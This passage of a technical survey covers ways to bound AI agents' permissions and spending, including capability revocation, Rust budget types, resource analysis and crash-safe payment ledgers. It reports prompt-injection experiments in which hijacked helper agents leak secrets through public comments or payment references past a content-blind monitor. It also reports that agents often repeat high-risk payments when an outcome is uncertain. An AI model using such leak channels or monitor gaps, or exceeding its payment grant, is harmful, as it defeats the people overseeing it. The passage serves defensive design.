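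Revoking a capability also revokes everything derived from it. If the company cancels the accounts agent's task, a helper that resumes an hour later can't finish the payment it had queued. AgentCap tokens also expire by themselves, but the prototype has no expiry times, so its capabilities last until someone revokes them.

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks by combining five office tasks, three places to hide an instruction and three kinds of violation. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, respectively. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. Correctly working code would always do so, because each attack required something outside the helper's capability.

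A comparison with a fixed list of approved destinations is more useful. In five tests, a helper tried to act after someone had cancelled its task, and in another five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an approved destination. The list allowed all ten actions, and DelegateGuard blocked them all. The first five results partly reflect the choice of list, because a harness could delete the list when it cancels the task. No list of destinations could have caught the other five, because it doesn't describe the data.

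In a longer test, Qwen2.5-7B agents exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal. DelegateGuard cut the attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9 of 45, and the agents completed all 45 runs that had no attack. All nine leaks came from the code-review task, in which the agent had to post a comment on a page that outsiders could read, and the hijacked agent put the secret in that comment.

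Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can avoid such leaks. A monitor that checks the holder, purpose, declared data type, operation and destination, but not the content, must either allow both an ordinary comment and one containing a secret or block both. The accounts agent could leak a secret this way through the reference text on a bank payment, which the supplier can read.

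They also tried a filter that looked for the secret in everything an agent sent. It stopped every leak in a set of 26 attacks, three of which got past DelegateGuard, but it blocked four of five legitimate actions. The filter had an advantage because it searched for a known marker that the researchers had planted in the secret, and real secrets have no such marker.

The monitor also can't correct a mistake in the original permission. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the starting capability, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

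### The delay before a revocation takes effect

A service can check a macaroon's or Biscuit's signature without contacting any other machine, so the check still works during a network failure elsewhere. But the signature remains valid after the company revokes the token. According to the Biscuit documentation, revocation requires a record outside the token.

Birgisson and colleagues describe four approaches to revoking tokens. The issuer can make tokens that expire quickly, or require recent evidence that a token is still good. The service can check an outside record, such as a list of revoked tokens. The issuer can also split the authority into several parts that the holder must collect afresh.

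Suppose a service downloads a list of revoked tokens at regular intervals. A revoked token can keep working for a time of at most

min(time left before expiry, download interval + delay in publishing the list).

A limit on uses matters most when revocation is slow. If a hijacked helper makes one payment a second and there is no revocation check, a token with ten minutes left allows 600 more payments, and one with 30 seconds left allows 30. If the token also permits only one payment, and the gateway enforces that limit, the helper can make at most one, however late the revocation arrives.

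Checking a shared record every time nearly removes the delay, but the check takes longer and no call can proceed if the record is unavailable. AgentCap typically takes about 80 microseconds to verify a token and 151 to verify a chain with three levels. DelegateGuard's check takes one or two microseconds. Neither figure includes the network trip to a gateway on another machine. That trip would still be short compared with the time a model needs to write a tool call, so for most agents an outage of the shared record is a bigger worry than its speed.

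Large systems often save recent permission decisions in several places, and a change has to reach all of them. Silverlock handles this for an agent that should lose some permissions before it reads sensitive data. The harness holds back the data until every component has stopped using the old permissions, cleared its saved decisions and confirmed both steps. The network also closes or rechecks open connections. The agent therefore never has both the data and the old permissions, but a single unreachable component can stop the task.

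Holding back data works because the harness still has the data. Once a payment has reached the bank, the harness no longer controls it, and revoking the token won't bring the money back.

The accounts agent could use different checks for different rights. A helper's token for reading invoices could work offline for a few minutes, since reading an invoice twice does no harm and a late revocation would let the helper read invoices for only a few minutes longer. Every payment should be checked against the gateway's shared record, even if an outage then delays payments to suppliers.

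## Budgets as values that cannot be copied

The accounts agent spends money even when it pays no supplier, because the company that runs its model charges for every call. The charge is usually by the token, and the text the model writes has a higher price than the text the harness sends. A helper that keeps retrying a failed request can therefore run up a large bill without accessing the bank. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected cases where this happened and built a Rust type to prevent some of them.

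### Sixty-three overruns

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". He counted 63 confirmed overruns between 2023 and April 2026. Another 47 entries cover related problems, mostly in frameworks whose maintainers acknowledged that a spending limit was missing or broken.

One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because the feature that shortens long conversations got stuck in a loop. Another person reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, most of the losses in the catalogue. In a third case, a component that was only meant to observe the agent sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call.

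To test his labels, Khan had a second person sort 113 entries without seeing them. The categories were fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, statements by maintainers and feature requests. The two agreed on 101 entries, or 89.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that two people would reach by chance, here about 35%:

κ = (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.84

That agreement is high, but it doesn't directly confirm the count of 63, because Khan separated confirmed overruns from other entries in a different step and the four categories don't preserve that division. The raters agreed much less about causes (κ = 0.44), so his counts of 27 retry loops and 11 delegation problems are rough.

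The catalogue shows that overruns recur in software that different teams developed independently. It doesn't show how common they are, because Khan chose projects that either offered a budget setting or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway costs, and he had no count of the agents that ran without trouble. He also looked at 20 popular projects chosen without those conditions and found likely cases in 12. But he judged these cases by himself, and for most of them he had read only the title and first comment.

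### A budget with one owner

Khan's `Budget` is a whole number inside a type that programs can't copy. He counts in units of $0.00001, which he calls micro-cents, although each is a thousandth of a cent. In simplified form, its main functions are:

```rust
fn spend(self, amount: u64) -> Result<(Budget, Receipt), BudgetError>;
fn split(self, amount: u64) -> Result<(Budget, Budget), BudgetError>;
fn merge(self, other: Budget) -> Budget;
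```

Each function takes ownership of the budget, as `pay` did with a permit. `spend` uses up the old budget and returns a smaller one, along with a receipt for the amount it set aside. `split` turns one budget into two with the same total, and `merge` combines two into one.

Suppose the accounts agent starts with $1.00 for model calls and gives part of it to its helpers:

```rust
let (agent, a) = agent.split(40_000)?;    // agent $0.60, A $0.40
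let (agent, b) = agent.split(30_000)?;    // agent $0.30, A $0.40, B $0.30
let task_a = spawn(read_invoices(a));     // A now owns its $0.40
let task_b = spawn(check_orders(b));      // B now owns its $0.30
let agent  = agent.merge(task_b.await?);  // B returns what it has left
```

After the first line, the original $1.00 budget no longer exists, and `agent` refers to the remaining $0.60. If helper B spends $0.05 and returns $0.25, the agent ends up with $0.55. As with purses, splitting and merging never increase the total, but here the compiler also rejects any later line in which the agent uses `a`.

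Khan made the type affine rather than linear because a function that stops early after an error shouldn't have to account for what is left of its budget. If a helper crashes, though, its unspent share is lost. The loss can't push spending over the limit, but it may leave the agent without enough money to finish the job.

Like Austral's root capability, the power to create budgets needs guarding. Khan restricts it to code that holds a special token, `BudgetMint`, and the build process checks a list of files that may use it. He also bans `unsafe` code in his own package, but a typical Rust agent relies on more than 100 other packages that could use `unsafe` code to forge a budget.

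The compiler also can't check whether an amount is sensible. In Khan's example, a comment gives the value of a 10,000-unit split as $0.01, but by his definition it is $0.10. Both are valid numbers, so the program compiles.

### Reserving the cost before the call

The program enforces the spending limit at runtime by subtraction. Before each call, it estimates the most the call could cost and subtracts that amount from the budget. If the budget is too small, it refuses the call without contacting the provider. After a successful call, it returns the difference between the estimate and the reported cost to the budget.

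Suppose a provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The agent wants to send 8,000 bytes of text and sets a limit of 400 tokens on the reply. A token normally covers at least one byte, so the text should contain no more than 8,000 tokens:

reservation = 8,000 × $0.000001 + 400 × $0.000005 = $0.010

If the text turns out to contain 2,000 tokens and the reply 100, the call costs $0.0025 and the program returns $0.0075 to the budget. Khan doubles the byte count for Claude models because in his worst case, with complicated tool descriptions, the provider billed for 1.88 times as many tokens as the byte count predicted.

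If B is the starting budget, then at every moment

cost of finished calls + reservations for calls in progress ≤ B.

As long as no call costs more than its reservation, the total is still within B when the last one finishes. The compiler and the subtraction contribute different parts of this result:

| Property | What enforces it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies a budget or uses it after giving it away | The compiler | Restricted minting and no forgery through `unsafe` code |
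| No call starts if its estimate exceeds the budget | Subtraction at runtime | Every call going through the budget |
| The provider's bill stays within the limit | Both of the above | The assumptions below |

Khan lists the assumptions behind the last row:

- The estimate of input tokens is never too low.
- The provider never bills for more output tokens than the limit in the request.
- Prices stay the same during the session.
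- The provider's usage report never understates the bill.
- Budgets stay below 2⁶³ units, so that the arithmetic can't overflow.

Usage reports do go wrong. Khan cites four issues in Pydantic AI, a Python agent framework, about missing or incorrect figures. To measure the effect, he simulated sessions with a $0.02 budget and a provider that reported only part of each cost:

| Share of the cost reported | Sessions over budget | Average overspend |
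|---|---|---|
| All | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| Half | 666 of 1,000 | 13.9% |
| One fifth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 137.9% |
| One tenth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 354.4% |

The program overspends because it returns too much money to the budget after each call. Checking the real bill after every three calls reduced the average overspend in the one-fifth case from about 138% to 23%, but Khan's library doesn't include this check. A program could instead treat every reservation as spent, which would remove its dependence on usage reports but make it run out of budget much sooner. Keeping the full reservation also makes sense when a program cancels a reply partway through, since the final usage figure may never arrive.

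The $500 limit on supplier payments needs fewer assumptions because the harness has the exact amount before it contacts the bank. For a $120 invoice, it can reserve $120 without estimating.

### Three children and sixty micro-cents

Khan ran the "forgetful-operator" experiment to isolate what the type adds. Three helpers, which he calls children, run at the same time and share a budget of 60 micro-cents. Each tries to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. The program estimates that a call costs 31 micro-cents, but it actually costs 23.

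In the careless version, written in Python, each child checks the budget before its call and records the cost afterwards. In simplified form:

```python
async def child(budget):
    if budget.can_admit(31):
        reply = await call_model()    # other children run during the wait
        budget.record_spend(23)
```

One child sees 60 micro-cents available and starts its call. Before the reply arrives, the other two children check and also see 60. All three calls go ahead and together cost 69.

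Khan compared this version with four others, running each 30 times:

| Version | Budget | Trials that overspent | Children that made a call | Spent per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Python, with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Rust, one shared budget with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 |

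In the locked Python version, a child checks the budget and reserves 31 micro-cents in a single step that no other child can interrupt. The next child can't start because only 29 micro-cents are left. The last row shows the same pattern in Rust, with a much shorter prompt that cost 1 micro-cent.

With a budget of 60 micro-cents, the split version gave each of the three children 20. That was less than the estimated cost of a call, so all three refused to make one, and the version stayed within its limit without doing any work. The lock let one child finish on the same budget. With a budget of 100, each child's share was 33, and all three could run.

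These trials demonstrate a mechanism and are not a statistical sample. Khan set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the 30 runs of each version were almost identical. In this setup, the careless version also stays within its limit if the budget is 69 or more.

The type therefore limits spending no better than a correct lock does, but it prevents some incorrect versions from compiling. Khan translated the careless program into Rust in three ways: giving one budget to two children, cloning the budget, and using the parent budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three. In Python, the careless version runs, and a reviewer could easily miss the mistake.

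Rust still accepts some programs with this flaw. A programmer could put a budget behind a lock, read the balance, release the lock, call the model and only then subtract the cost. The function that contacts the provider has to require proof of a reservation, so that no program can make the call first and subtract the cost later.

### A tie with four lines of Python

For a single agent, the type made no difference to spending. Khan wrote a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates, and neither it nor the Rust version overspent in 30 runs. Something like this would be enough:

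```python
cost = estimate(prompt)
if cost > left:
    raise OverBudget
left -= cost
```

He also compared the type with existing ways of limiting agents, using a retry loop with a $0.02 budget. All five alternatives overspent in all 30 runs, while the Rust version never did. Three of them (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) limited the number of steps, which is a poor measure of cost because one call can be far more expensive than another. The other two tracked cost but checked it only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. The comparison shows the value of reserving money in advance, but it isn't evidence for the type itself, given how well the counter did.

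Khan's best evidence that reservation works comes from a more varied set of 160 runs at four temperatures. No run exceeded its budget or blocked a call that it should have allowed.

The type could help with fewer of the catalogued problems than the reservation could. Only 11 of the 110 entries involve delegation between agents, and none of the 21 projects uses Rust as its main language. Khan also wrote a Python version, but it detects a reused budget only when the program runs, unless the programmer uses an experimental plug-in for a Python type checker.

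### Money set aside and not spent

Safe estimates set aside more money than calls actually use. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, although the median was 2.5. An adaptive version lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the ratio close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

An agent that makes one call at a time gets most of its reservation back before the next call, so over-reservation matters mainly near the end of the budget. When many helpers are waiting for replies at once, over-reservation can block work the agent could afford. In the experiment with the lock, two calls would have cost 46 of the 60 micro-cents, but the reservations allowed only one.

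Khan also added his library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave an agent $0.05 for 40 tasks. It completed 22, refused 18 and spent $0.0404. When four helpers drew on one shared pool of the same size, they made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. The pool kept the total within the limit but let one helper take nearly half the calls. Splitting the budget would have guaranteed each helper a share, but one might have run out while another had money left.

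Reasoning models are harder to budget for because they produce hidden text before they answer, and the provider charges for it. Khan estimates that this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the answer, and reports that the usual limit on output doesn't cover it. The assumption about output tokens then fails, and so does the guarantee. He recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning first and reserving enough for all of it. If a provider's output limit includes reasoning, the assumption holds, but the reservation still has to cover the longest reasoning the limit allows.

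### Working out the cost in advance

A runtime budget stops an agent when the money runs out, perhaps halfway through its work. Some type systems can instead calculate, before a program starts, an upper limit on the resources it will use. The best established is automatic amortized resource analysis.

This method attaches a supply of units, called potential, to the program's data, and every costly step has to draw on that supply. As *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (2019) explains, the potential at each point must cover the next step and whatever potential the program needs afterwards. If Φᵢ is the potential before step i and cᵢ is the cost of that step, then

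Φᵢ ≥ cᵢ + Φᵢ₊₁.

Adding these inequalities for all m steps cancels the potentials in between:

Φ₀ ≥ c₀ + c₁ + … + cₘ₋₁ + Φₘ

Potential can't be negative, so a program can use at most Φ₀ units in total, where Φ₀ is the potential at the start. To find this limit, the programmer only needs to know how much potential the input carries, not which steps will run. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Two-Sided Amortized Resource Analysis*, describe a function that uses up to 3 units for each item in a list and 5 more at the end. Its type requires a list with 3 units of potential per item, plus a constant 5, so the function uses at most 3n + 5 units on a list of n items.

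### Summarising n emails

Suppose a program summarises a list of emails, with one model call for each:

```
function summariseAll(emails):
    if emails is empty: return empty list
    summary = askModel(first email)          // at most k tokens
    return summary + summariseAll(the rest)
```

Give each email k units of potential, one for each token that its call may use. A list of n emails then carries kn units. The first call uses at most k, which leaves k(n − 1) for the other n − 1 emails:

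kn = k + k(n − 1)

The same equation holds for the rest of the list, and an empty list uses no tokens, so the whole program uses at most kn tokens. k must include the instructions, the email and the summary, so it is a true limit only if the harness truncates long emails and caps the length of each summary.

Now add a final call that combines the summaries into a report. Let k be 2,000 and let each summary contain at most 100 tokens. The final call also needs 500 tokens for its instructions and the report. Each email now has to carry 2,100 units: 2,000 for its own call and 100 that pass to its summary, ready to pay for reading it later. The limit becomes

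2,100n + 500 tokens.

For 50 emails, that is 105,500 tokens, or about $0.21 at $2 per million. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, the harness can calculate before the first call that it should accept at most 47 emails. This check is necessary because anyone can email the accounts agent, so outsiders partly control n.

*Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (2026) describes function types that specify how much potential the caller must supply with the argument and how much comes back with the result. The 100 units on each summary are part of the result.

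### Why potential must not be copied

If a program gave the same list of emails to two functions, and each relied on 2,100 units per email, the program would use those units twice, although the limit included them only once. Chen and Wang's rules therefore divide the potential between the two uses, much as linear logic divides variables between the two halves of a pair. But the branches of an "if" statement can all rely on the same potential, because only one of them will run.

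A program may leave potential unused, just as it may drop an affine budget, so the potential is an upper limit on the resources it uses. If the rules required the program to use every unit, its resource use would never vary.

Finding a suitable potential is the hard part. Chen and Wang's prototype verified upper limits on resource use for 14 of 19 small programs, with some help from the programmer's annotations. One program it couldn't handle had nested loops, so its resource use grew with the square of the input size. Other versions of the method can handle polynomial, exponential or logarithmic growth, according to *Efficient Cost Bounds with Linear Maps* (2025).

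*Resource-Aware Session Types for Digital Contracts* (2019) combines this method with values that can't be copied. It presents Nomos, a language for blockchain programs in which digital assets are linear and the compiler works out a limit on "gas", the fee for running a program. In eight case studies, including auctions and elections, the compiler found each limit in less than 10 milliseconds. Gas is easier to predict than the cost of a model call because the blockchain fixes a price for each operation in advance.

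### Adding up costs in types

Graded types take a more direct approach, attaching a cost to a piece of code and combining the costs of its parts. In the version that Mannucci and Thuro (2025) describe in *Resource-Bounded Type Theory*, each program has a calculated limit b and a budget r, and its actual cost k should satisfy

k ≤ b ≤ r.

Costs add up when one step follows another. For an "if" statement, the rules take the more expensive branch. If the agent spends 1 cent checking an order, then either 2 cents on a short question or 5 cents on a long one, the limit is

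1 + max(2, 5) = 6 cents.

Mannucci and Thuro state a theorem that the actual cost never exceeds this limit in programs without recursion. They handle recursive functions through separate proofs. But their published rules have a gap even without recursion. Consider a function that takes another function and runs it twice:

```
function twice(f):
    f()
    f()
```

Their rules charge nothing for mentioning the variable `f` and count the cost of the function it stands for only once, when the program passes it to `twice`. If each call to that function costs 5 cents, the calculated limit is 5 cents plus a small overhead, but the program spends 10 cents because `twice` calls the function two times. The proof assumes that replacing a variable with its value never makes a program more expensive, which isn't true when the value is a function. Amortized analysis avoids this mistake by requiring the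 caller to supply potential for every call.

### When the model chooses the number of calls

The limit for the email program relies on a list that gets shorter with each call. An ordinary agent has no such list:

```
while not finished:
    action = askModel(history)
    history = history + run(action)
```

The loop runs until the model ends it, so nothing in the program limits the number of iterations. If each call uses at most k tokens and the model makes N calls, the total is at most kN. But N is unknown until the agent stops, and an attacker's email could make the model keep going. The history also grows with every step, so later calls may use more than k tokens.

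Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave models even more freedom in *Recursive Language Models*. Their system stores a long document outside the model's context and lets the model write programs that call further models on parts of it. A single program can start any number of these calls. On one set of questions about a long text, the system cost an average of $1.10 per question with GPT-5, with a standard deviation of $3.25. Sending the text directly to GPT-5 cost an average of $0.14, with a standard deviation of $0.02, but the model answered fewer questions correctly.

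It's possible to keep much of this ability and still fix the number of calls. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, replaced the model's programs with fixed code that splits a document into pieces, calls the model on each piece and combines the answers. If the code splits each piece in two until none is longer than τ tokens, a document of n tokens needs

2ᵈ + 1 calls, where d = ⌈log₂(n/τ)⌉,

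provided that ordinary code combines the answers. The extra call identifies the type of task. A document of 100,000 tokens with pieces of at most 10,000 needs four rounds of splitting, and therefore 17 calls.

Roy and colleagues compared the two approaches on nine open-weight models and four kinds of task. The fixed code did better in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and task, and was typically three to four times as fast. So a predictable cost doesn't have to make an agent less useful, at least for questions about long documents. An accounts agent that must respond to whatever arrives in its mailbox is harder to reduce to a fixed pattern.

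The simpler remedy is to limit the number of steps. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) proves that n steps of an agent loop cost at most n times the price of the most expensive call. An agent limited to 20 steps, with calls at $0.01 each, would spend at most $0.20. This limit comes entirely from the number 20, which a person chose, and not from any information about the model in the types.

It also counts only one paid call per step, although a step in Liu's own description includes a model call and then a tool call. If both cost money, the limit should be

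n × (most expensive model call + most expensive tool call).

The proof also assumes that each step continues the loop at most once, but Liu's types allow a step to copy the reference that continues the loop and use it twice. The number of steps can then double at each level, so a limit of 20 levels allows 2²⁰ − 1 steps, or about a million. Giving the reference an affine type would prevent this.

The harness for the accounts agent could use both kinds of limit. Ordinary code controls the loop that summarises the morning's emails, so the harness could calculate the cost of that loop before starting it. Where the model decides what to do next, the harness would have to reserve money before every call and stop when the budget ran out. A malicious email could still cause the agent to waste the whole budget, leaving the remaining invoices unread.

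## Keeping a shared budget intact through crashes and lost messages

Khan's `Budget` type prevents copying inside one program, but the accounts agent's helpers may run on other machines. The harness then has to move shares of the budget by message, and a message can arrive late, twice or not at all. Zhu and Wang, in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how this can cause overspending even when the agent divides its budget correctly.

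### Three payments from a grant of two

Suppose the accounts agent has the right to make two payments and gives one to each of its helpers, A and B. Zhu and Wang's example then goes like this:

| Event | Payments still allowed | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives A and B one payment each | A 1, B 1 | 0 |
| B pays a supplier | A 1 | 1 |
| A sends a payment request, but no reply arrives | None | 1 |
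| The harness assumes that A has failed and refunds its payment to the agent | Agent 1 | 1 |
| The agent gives the refund to B, which pays again | None | 2 |
| A's original payment goes through | None | 3 |

The helpers' shares never added up to more than two, and neither helper spent more than it held. The refund was the mistake, because when the harness stopped waiting, it couldn't tell whether A's payment had failed or was still on its way. A longer wait wouldn't have settled the question, because a reply can always take longer than the wait.

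A rule about how agents divide a budget can't stop an agent from overspending its share. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) require that the shares an agent gives its helpers total no more than its own budget, and any unused share returns to a common pool. In 50 trials with three agents working in sequence, no division broke this rule. But one agent used 56,000 tokens from a budget of 40,000 before the monitor, which checks only between actions, stopped it. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the total budget for surprises. Even 15% of their 100,000-token total would not have covered this 16,000-token overrun if the other agents had spent their full shares.

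Ye and Tan's limits did work against runaway loops. On 70 programming problems, agents with a token budget and at most three rounds of revision used 3,461 tokens on average, while agents with no token budget and up to six rounds used 34,606. The agents without a budget solved 60.0% of the problems and those with one solved 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Token use without a budget had a standard deviation of about 73,000, so a few runaway cases probably account for much of the saving. Ye and Tan did not test crashes or lost replies.

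### Keeping track of every payment

In Zhu and Wang's repair, the ledger keeps each unit of the budget in exactly one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

A unit moves between them in this order:

1. The agent transfers the unit to one helper. While the unit is in transit nobody can spend it, and afterwards only that helper can.
2. Before the helper pays, its ledger reserves the unit and records the payment's details, its maximum cost and a key that identifies it.
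3. The ledger moves the unit into quarantine, and only then does the request go to the gateway.
4. A signed receipt commits the unit. Proof that the payment did not and cannot happen makes it available again. If neither arrives, an administrator can forfeit the unit, and nobody can ever spend it.

Here is the same example with these rules:

| Event | Available | In transit | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed | Forfeited |
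|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the grant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It sends one unit to each helper | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both helpers accept | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B pays and receives a receipt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A reserves its unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A sends its request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No reply arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B tries to pay again and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
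| *Either* a receipt for A's payment arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *or* the gateway proves that A's payment can't happen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *or* an administrator gives up on A's unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every row adds up to two, but this alone would not have prevented the third payment. In the faulty version, the refund made A's unit available and B's second payment committed it, so the ledger still added up to two while the bank made three payments. Zhu and Wang therefore also require effect conservation. Each real payment must match exactly one operation in the ledger, no operation may cover two payments, and

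cost of settled payments + maximum cost of unresolved payments ≤ budget.

A forfeited unit always counts at its maximum cost, even if a receipt turns up later.

The ledger separates reserved units from quarantined ones because only reserved units can be released immediately after a crash. If A's machine crashes while the unit is reserved, the ledger shows that the request was never sent. If it crashes after the unit moves to quarantine, the request may or may not have been sent. A crash just before sending can therefore leave money on hold for a payment that nobody requested. Sending first and recording afterwards would be worse, since a crash in between could leave a real payment with no record.

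### Retrying with the same key

The key lets the gateway recognise a repeated request. If A's harness sends the request again with the same key, the gateway returns the earlier result without paying again. If the key is the same but the details have changed, the gateway rejects the request. A service that handles repeats this way is called idempotent.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that after a timeout, an agent may change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool instead of retrying the same call. Helper A might replace one payment of $120 with two of $60, which would look like new payments and get new keys. The total would stay within budget because the original $120 is still in quarantine. But if A has another $120 available, it could pay the supplier twice.

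Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents repeat a request when the outcome of the first is uncertain. They tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, with four causes of uncertainty. The agent requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart.

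Single-use tokens don't solve this problem. If the confirmation for token 82 gets lost, the agent can ask for permission again and receive token 83. In Xu and colleagues' test, a system that tracked only token identifiers refused every used token but issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated requests.

Their system, CapLease, attaches the limit to the user's confirmation instead. Its database allows only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, so a repeated request leads back to the old record. Before the payment goes out, the database marks the record as prepared and gives it a key, which every retry must use. If the user approved b payments, then

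payments made ≤ payments admitted ≤ payments authorised ≤ b.

The number of payments made is guaranteed not to exceed the number admitted only if the receiving service is idempotent. Xu and colleagues ran 12,000 tests in which they killed and restarted the process at one of twelve points, and found no duplicate payments with an idempotent service. Duplicates did appear when the service wasn't idempotent. An ordinary server ledger with the same records did as well as CapLease, so the protection comes from the lasting record rather than the form of the token.

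CapLease also has to recognise when differently worded requests ask for the same action. It failed to match 0.9% of 324 pairs of equivalent requests, compared with 13.9% without rules written for each tool. Its guarantee is narrower than Zhu and Wang's because it limits how often an approved action can happen, not how much of a shared budget many different actions use in total.

A stable key is not always enough for a safe retry. Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, compared four ways to recover a refund, using 42 scripted cases for each. They ran every case on two systems for managing agent workflows, LangGraph and Temporal, and got the same results on both:

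| What the program does after an interruption | Cases handled safely | Refunds completed correctly | Outcomes left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request again with a new key | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Checks permission, then sends it with a new key | 36 | 15 | 6 |
| Sends it again with the same key | 31 | 16 | 0 |
| Looks up the old request and never resends | 42 | 21 | 6 |

In the other 15 cases for each method, the program correctly refused to start. Reusing the key failed when the payment service didn't detect repeats, when it no longer had the key on record, or when someone had withdrawn permission before the retry. The lookup method kept the budget reserved in its six unknown cases. Marla and Bhatnagar used no language model or real payment service, and wrote the programs, the simulated service and the checker themselves. The counts show which mistakes are possible but don't measure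 how common they are.

### Proving that a payment did not happen

If the harness looks up A's payment and the gateway finds nothing, the payment could still go through, because the request may be travelling through the network. *AID-Guard* (2026), which describes another authorization system for agents, likewise doesn't treat a missing response as evidence that nothing happened.

In Zhu and Wang's design, each credit (a share of the budget with one owner) has a generation number. To recover A's unit, the harness has the gateway install a fence, which makes the gateway reject new requests from the old generation, including A's if it arrives later. The fence doesn't cancel a payment that the gateway has already accepted, so A's unit becomes available again only after the gateway confirms that it never accepted A's request and never will.

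The gateway must enforce the fence. If the new generation were recorded only in the harness's database, A could reconnect after the refund and the gateway would still accept its old request.

### When the helpers can't reach each other

Now suppose a network failure separates A and B while one payment remains that belongs to neither. It might seem useful to let either helper make it, so that work can continue. Zhu and Wang show why this can't be safe:

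- If only A has an invoice, A must be able to pay it without hearing from B.
- If only B has an invoice, B must be able to pay it without hearing from A.
- If both have invoices, each helper has the same information as when it was the only one with an invoice. Both therefore pay, and one unit funds two payments.

Choosing at random doesn't guarantee safety either, because any rule that might let each helper pay alone might also let both pay.

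The solution is to decide before the failure who owns the unit. Database designers call this escrow. Balegas, Serra and colleagues used it to build a bounded counter, a number that several data centres can change without pushing it past a fixed limit (*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, 2015).

Suppose the counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10. There are then 30 rights to subtract one. In their example, one data centre starts with all 30, gives 10 to each of two others and uses 5 itself:

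rights left = created + received − given away − used = 30 + 0 − 20 − 5 = 5

Each data centre itself records the rights it uses or gives away, so that part of its total is always current. Records of rights that other centres have sent it may not have arrived yet. Its total can therefore be too low but never too high, so it can't use more rights than it has.

Balegas and colleagues tested the bounded counter in three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe. Ordinary counters that started at 6,000 and updated one another with a delay went past the limit, and went further past it as more clients took part. The bounded counter never went past the limit, and under light load it added about 2 milliseconds to each operation. With a single central counter, distant clients have to wait for a round trip between data centres, which takes roughly 80 to 160 milliseconds.

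As with Khan's split budgets, one helper can run out of money while another has some left, and a helper that loses its connection can't request more. Balegas and colleagues reduce this problem by moving rights between data centres in the background. A data centre that is running low requests half the difference between its rights and those of a centre with more, and no centre gives away more than half of what it has. These transfers stop when the connection fails.

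If a data centre fails for good, the others can recover its unused rights from their records. For payments, this could repeat the refund that caused the original problem. The gateway would first have to block the failed helper and account for every request it had sent.

### When branches rejoin

Suppose A and B both consult a third helper, which has $50 left. Each then mentions that $50 in the results it sends to a reviewer. If the reviewer's software adds the two figures, the reviewer appears to have $100, although both figures refer to the same $50.

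A balance alone can't reveal this mistake, so Zhu and Wang treat every unit as if it had its own number. If both results refer to dollars 201 to 250, the ledger rejects the attempt to add them. If one refers to dollars 201 to 250 and the other to dollars 301 to 350, the ledger can create a new credit of $100, as long as it cancels both old credits in the same step. It must also check that the old credits are still current, because a record of an earlier transfer may describe money that has since been transferred again.

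Receiving another agent's results therefore gives the reviewer no claim to that agent's budget. The money needs a transfer of its own.

### Model checking and deliberate crashes

Zhu and Wang proved their safety results by hand and also tested small versions by model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach. Their model of payments and refunds had two units, two workers and two generations. The checker explored all 16,592 states and found no violations. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, it found the overspend within a few steps.

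This model gives each unit exactly one location, so it could not have revealed a unit in two places at once. A separate model of splitting and joining credits can represent that error, but it has only four units and 21 states. Checking it under the full rules found no violations. When joins skipped the checks for overlapping and out-of-date credits, the model reached a state with eight spendable units instead of four. Both checks were removed together, so the result doesn't show what each contributes.

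Zhu and Wang also built a working version with two processes, one for a helper's ledger and one for the gateway, each with its own database. Over ten test cases, they killed a process nine times, for example just before or after it saved a reservation, a quarantine or a receipt. A separate checker found no violations, and it caught the overspend when they added the faulty refund. This version can't transfer credit between ledgers or join credits, so the evidence for those features comes only from the proofs and the small models. Zhu and Wang did not publish the test code with the paper.

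### What the gateway has to guarantee

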